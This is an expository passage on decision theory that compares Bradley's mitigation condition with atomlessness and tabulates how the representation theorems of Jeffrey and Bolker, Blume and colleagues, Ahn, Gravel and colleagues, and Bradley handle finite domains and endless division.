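Bradley's theorem also requires propositions to be endlessly divisible. A condition he calls mitigation requires that, for any two factual propositions, some further detail makes one exactly as desirable as the other. For example, some version of a pleasant swim must be just as bad as a lost lawsuit. An atom has no version but itself, so it would have to be exactly as desirable as every other factual proposition. There can therefore be no atoms unless the agent is indifferent between all factual propositions.

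Mitigation is much stronger than atomlessness. When coin tosses divided the student's first-choice place, every part was still worth 1, so her algebra was atomless but violated mitigation. Broome's claim that no proposition has a value independent of further uncertainty is true of any agent who satisfies mitigation. Bradley admits that the condition is far from weak, but he regards it as a technical aid that doesn't distort the result. Assuming it lets him drop Bolker's requirement that the algebra contain infinite disjunctions, so every prospect could in principle be expressed by a sentence.

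### What a finite reasoner could satisfy exactly

| Theory | What the agent ranks | Can the domain be finite? | Endless division? | Do worlds reappear? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jeffrey and Bolker | Possible propositions | No | Yes | Only up to sets of probability zero |
| Blume and colleagues | Programs | Yes | No | Yes, as full sets of answers to her tests |
| Ahn | Sets of lotteries | No | Yes, except for single lotteries | No, but single lotteries have utilities |
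| Gravel and colleagues | Finite sets of objects | No | No, but endless new objects | No, but single objects have utilities |
| Bradley | Propositions and conditionals | No | Yes | No |

Only the agent who ranks programs can meet all of a theorem's conditions with a finite ranking. That ranking can still be large, since three tests and two choices give 2⁸ = 256 different programs, and five tests give about 4.3 billion. But Blume and colleagues' theorem applies to any selection of programs, so the ranking can be limited to the few that are options in one decision.

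Unlike Jeffrey's agent, this agent has no definite probabilities and ranks only what she could do, so hot weather can't be good or bad news for her. A finite reasoner who wants to rank news can use a finite algebra of propositions and obey Domotor's axioms, but her probabilities will be no more definite. The program theory also doesn't yet cover new concepts. Blume and colleagues leave for later work the question of how its agent should respond when she becomes aware of a new test.

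The theorems, not the formulas, require infinite domains. A person can satisfy Bradley's equations exactly with the four combinations of drink and weather, and Gravel and colleagues' weighted average with three climate studies. But her ranking would not be rich enough in either case for the theorems to derive the formulas' numbers from it.
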